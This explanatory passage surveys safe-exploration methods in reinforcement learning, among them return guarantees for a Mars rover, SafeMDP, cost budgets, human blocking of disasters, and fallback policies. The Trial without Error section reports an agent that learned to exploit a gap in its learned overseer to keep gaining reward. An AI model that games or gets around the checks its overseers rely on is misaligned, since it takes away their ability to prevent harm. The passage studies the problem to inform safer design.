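Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the entropy of the rover's beliefs about the terrain.

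| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover under even the strictest requirement in the table learned more than twice as much. With a 100% requirement, the rover could not explore at all. A rover that met a 98% requirement only in the averaged environment did as badly as the unrestricted one.

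The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home. The 98% therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk over the whole journey can exceed 2%.

### Growing a certified safe area

A state can be harmful in itself, even if the agent can get back from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that checks both that a state is safe and that the agent can get back from it. The agent knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is at or above a threshold. The agent can measure this value, with some noise, only in the state it is in.

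To judge states it hasn't visited, the agent makes the same kind of smoothness assumption as the asking-for-help and abstaining agents. It assumes that the safety values of two states differ by at most a known constant L times the distance between them. The agent also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the safety value of every state with a margin of error, which is narrower near past measurements.

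1. Start with a set of states that the designer knows to be safe and that safe paths connect in both directions.
2. For each other state, take the lowest plausible safety value of some certified state and subtract L times the distance to it. If the result is still at or above the threshold, the new state passes.
3. Certify the new state only if the agent can reach it in one step from the certified area and can get back through states that have passed.
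4. Find the certified states where a good measurement could help certify further states. Go to the one with the widest margin of error, by the shortest safe path, and measure there.
5. Repeat until all these margins are narrow enough.

Suppose a rover starts on square 0 of a row of squares spaced a metre apart. The threshold is 0, L is 1 per metre, and the rover allows for a measurement error of 0.1. The true safety values of squares 0 to 5 are 1.5, 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, so only square 5 is unsafe. Suppose also that each measurement happens to be exact.

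| Square measured | Measurement | Lowest plausible value | Lowest possible value on the next square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The rover certifies squares 1, 2 and 3 in turn and then stops, because as far as it knows square 4 could have a value of −0.2. Square 4 is in fact safe, but the rover can never establish this with L at 1. If the designer knew that the value changes by at most 0.7 per metre, the rover could also certify square 4, since 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and it would stop there. If square 3 lay at the foot of a drop that the rover could roll down but not climb, the square would fail the third step of the algorithm despite its high safety value.

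Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, their agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, the agent also certifies as safe every state that any algorithm could certify to the required accuracy without taking a risk. If a crevasse separates the agent from a better region, it never crosses, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated therefore doesn't apply to it.

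In a test on height data from a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill and a crater, a simulated rover using the algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. Without the return check, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the safety check, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move. A rover that measured wherever it was most uncertain, whether or not this could enlarge the safe area, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the safe area.

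In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used less caution than the theorem requires. They set the margin of error to about 1.4 standard deviations and tuned the model to make the rover both safe and effective. However, they left room for mistakes by setting the threshold at a slope of 25 degrees, although the rover could climb 30.

Gaussian processes are slow because their computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with weighted averages of nearby measurements. The agent stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of states within a fixed distance λ, so the computation per measurement doesn't grow with experience. However, the margin of error never falls below L × λ, because averaging over neighbouring states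 blurs the differences between them.

On another piece of Martian terrain, their algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an older method with Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for their algorithm and 674 for the older method. The 1,979 can't all be different states, because the map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe, so their claim to have found nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful. They used the same L as in their tests on randomly generated maps, so the theorem covers the Martian test only if the terrain happens to stay within that limit.

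Both algorithms also assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) presents a method for environments where actions have random results, and tests it in simulation and on hardware.

### Cost budgets

In many tasks there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe states, and some harm is tolerable if there isn't too much of it. A constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a cost to the usual reward. For a race car, the reward might measure progress towards the goal and the cost might measure the force of collisions. The agent's task is to

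maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the budget. The agent can't make up for a collision by driving faster, as it could if both counted towards a single reward. The designer also doesn't need to fit catastrophes and everyday success onto one scale, which made AIXI's caution so sensitive to the choice of rewards.

A policy can stay within this budget and still cause a disaster, because the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose a fatal crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per attempt. A policy that crashes in one attempt out of a hundred stays within the budget, but its chance of getting through 500 attempts without a crash is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

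Violations of the budget itself are also likely during learning, because the agent doesn't know beforehand what its policy will cost. In the common primal-dual method, the agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ is the weight on the cost. The algorithm raises λ if the cost has exceeded the budget and lowers it if the cost has stayed below. The agent thus becomes more careful only after it has done too much harm. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once learning has converged.

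### A person who blocks disasters

A person watching the agent can prevent some disasters. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. Each time the agent proposed an action that would cause a disaster, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

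| Game | What counted as a disaster | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No disasters |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. Blocking didn't seem to hold back learning. In Pong, the Blocker even stopped an agent that had earlier received rewards for moving into the forbidden zone.

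Agents that were penalized heavily for each disaster but not blocked from causing it never entirely stopped. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer encounters it, and continued training on other situations can overwrite what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a disastrous action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. Its attempts at such actions became rarer only when the experimenters switched learning off.

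The Blocker failed in Road Runner because the agent could earn points more easily by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version blocked the usual ways of dying. After about 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked different from most of the Blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to what it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the rate by a factor of 20, but even a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame means about a hundred deaths in a million frames.

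An exploring agent can thus search for its overseer's mistakes without intending to. It tries many variations and increasingly repeats those that the Blocker misses and that bring reward.

The time that people must spend limits the method further. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per disaster × disasters needed to train the Blocker

In Pong, a human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and needed to see 120 disasters, which occurred about once every 166 observations, so collecting the training data took about 4.4 hours. If the agent already avoided most disasters and caused only one per 100,000 observations, collecting the same data would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

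The experiments also covered only disasters that a person could avert at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent might build a model of its world from safe experience and use it to recognise disasters it has never caused. Both methods described next do this.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Engineers often have a policy that does a task safely but not very well. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández describe an algorithm that gradually improves such a policy. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business management task.

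Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a current version called SOOPER. Its cautious policy, the "prior policy", can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent also learns a model, at first from the same simulator or data, that predicts the results of its actions and how uncertain these predictions are. Before each action, it calculates

cost so far + highest plausible cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy

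If the total is below the budget, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It may take a corner faster than usual if doing so and then driving cautiously would add at most 5, for a total of 9. If the corner could add 7, the total would be 11, so the prior policy takes the corner.

The agent can try riskier plans in its learned model. A simulated attempt ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would then earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing control to the prior policy if it can do better within the budget. It also gets a bonus for plans that lead to situations its model predicts poorly. As the model improves, the highest plausible cost falls, and the agent can take actions it previously had to leave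 to the prior policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt. The total regret over N attempts grows roughly as √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to learn. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average regret per attempt tends to zero. This requires four assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
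- The environment's behaviour, the reward and the cost change smoothly, at rates no higher than known limits.
- The environment's behaviour isn't too complicated, by a measure that also has a known limit.
- The prior policy stays within the budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible. From every state, its future cost is also no higher than that of the best policy.

The last condition is hard to meet because it includes states that the prior policy would never enter on its own. For example, a policy that drives slowly and carefully may be poor at recovering from a high-speed skid.

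In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with deliberately wrong dynamics and then let the agent learn with the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five and performed at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within it. It also worked in a task where the agent saw only images, and when the prior policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

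The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. These results are good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but the car ran a single short task, and somebody returned it to the start after each attempt.

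### Checking a plan against many models

Vignola and colleagues check the whole plan before an attempt instead of using a fallback during it. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws many models of the environment at random from the designer's initial beliefs and corrects them as data arrive. The agent may follow a plan only if the plan's expected cost is below the budget by some margin in every model.

SBSRL explores only as much as it needs to. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those that are safe and expected to pass through enough uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe plan is informative enough, the agent gives up no expected reward by exploring. If no safe plan is informative enough, it stops exploring permanently. BayesExp has a similar threshold, but it considers informative plans whether or not they are safe.

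If one of the sampled models is close enough to the truth, the plan is also safe in reality. The proof may require a very large number of models. Suppose four numbers describe the state, the environment departs from the designer's initial guess by at most B = 2, and a randomly drawn prediction rule for one of these numbers has a 37% chance of staying within the required tolerance of that guess. The formula then requires about 750,000 models for a 99% chance that at least one is close enough to the truth. With nine numbers, it requires more than two trillion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not apply with so few.

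In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every attempt and reached nearly optimal performance. A version that checked plans only against the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks, for much the same reason that Moldovan and Abbeel's rover couldn't rely on an averaged environment. In three repetitions on a real race car, SBSRL started from recorded trajectories, improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit on energy lost in collisions, while the version with the average model lost more energy this way. Staying within the limit didn't necessarily mean avoiding all contact.

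The papers on SOOPER and SBSRL share four authors, so their hardware results are not independent. On the car, both methods use groups of neural networks instead of the models in their proofs. Both papers name learning without resets as an open problem, and both leave open how to extend their guarantees from total expected cost to limits that must hold in each state.

### When the designer's knowledge is wrong

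The safety guarantees still hold if the designer sets L too high. If L is 2 in the example with the row of squares, the rover stays safe but can't certify even square 1, so it never leaves its starting square. If L is 0.3, the guarantee fails. The rover wrongly calculates from its measurement on square 1 that square 5, four metres away, has a value of at least 1.5 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.3. The true value is −0.5, so the rover may drive onto an unsafe square. At a cliff edge, where the safety value drops suddenly, any L that makes exploration possible may be too low.

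The safety function may also measure the wrong thing. If a rover measures slopes correctly, its guarantee about slopes holds, but it can still sink into loose sand on level ground. A cost budget has the same weakness because it limits only the harm that the designer counted as a cost.

If SafeMDP's starting set wrongly includes an unsafe state, the damage is limited. The algorithm assumes only that a starting state's value is at least the threshold, so the mistake can't make neighbouring states look safe, provided the other assumptions hold. But the agent may enter the unsafe state at any time, so SafeMDP no longer guarantees that it never visits one. In SOOPER, an unsafe prior policy is more serious, because the agent has nothing safer to switch to if that policy exceeds the budget.

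Moldovan and Abbeel's return guarantee holds on average over possible environments, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If blocked passages are more common than the agent believes, its real chance of returning can be lower than δ, and no later step in the algorithm corrects for this once the agent is stuck.

SOOPER allows for an inaccurate simulator as long as the designer states correctly how inaccurate it can be. The agent considers every model within that margin, and the guarantee holds if the real environment is one of them. If it isn't, the highest cost that the agent considers plausible may be lower than the real cost, and the agent may take an action that it should have left to the prior policy. More data won't necessarily correct this, because in the theory the agent keeps only models that fit both the stated margin and its observations, so it never considers a model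 that the margin excluded.
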